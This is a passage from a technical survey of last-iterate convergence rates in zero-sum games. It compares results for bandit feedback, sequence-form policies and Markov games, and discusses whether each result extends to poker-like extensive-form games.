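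With exact gradients, this reduction turns any average-iterate guarantee into the same guarantee for the last iterate. It covers sequence-form policies because it requires only closed convex policy sets and payoffs that are linear in each player's policy. Cai and colleagues prove a rate of 1/T for matrix games and for many-player networks of matrix games.

With bandit feedback, the players have to estimate the gradient, and the subtraction used to recover it magnifies any error. In the hundredth phase, an error of 0.01 in the estimate for the average policy becomes an error of about 1 in the recovered gradient. The players therefore repeat the same policy for about t⁴ rounds in phase t, mixing in uniform play with probability 1/t, and average the losses they see for each action. The gap in phase t is of order 1/t, but the first t phases take about t⁵ rounds, so after T rounds the gap is of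 order T^(−1/5), with high probability. This result covers only players who choose one action per round. Extending it to trees would require a new estimate and a new bound on its error.

In their 2026 paper on bilinear games, Maiti and colleagues adapt the reduction to any compact convex policy set. Sequence-form policies qualify once their redundant coordinates are removed, although the paper doesn't discuss extensive-form games. Phase t now takes only about t³ rounds, and the last iterate converges at a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability. The algorithm only needs an efficient way to find the best policy for a given gradient, which on a game tree takes one bottom-up pass.

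However, the players must be told the exact expected loss of the two policies in each round, whereas in a real game they see only the loss of the actions they drew. Maiti and colleagues stress that results for the two kinds of feedback aren't directly comparable, and they leave open the best rate when players are told expected losses.

### Markov games

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a last-iterate convergence rate of t^(−1/4) in games where the players move between states and discount future rewards. The guarantee holds with high probability in all rounds at once, and the players don't see each other's actions. The best earlier rate for this setting was slightly slower than t^(−1/9).

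The algorithm keeps a separate policy for each state and updates it with importance sampling and a log-barrier. The importance-sampling estimate divides only by the probability of the chosen action at the current state, because a separate running estimate of each state's value accounts for later rewards. Every action also keeps a minimum probability, which falls as learning progresses. Changes in the estimated values of future states alter the game the players are trying to learn at the current state, so Zhang limits how far these estimates can move and lowers the strength of the log-barrier more slowly while the estimates are still inaccurate.

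This result doesn't cover sequence-form policies either, because both players see the current state, which in poker would mean seeing each other's cards. The theorem also assumes that the players reach every state within a bounded expected time, whatever fixed policies they use. The small game violates this assumption even if it restarts after every episode, because a player who always chooses R never reaches x2.
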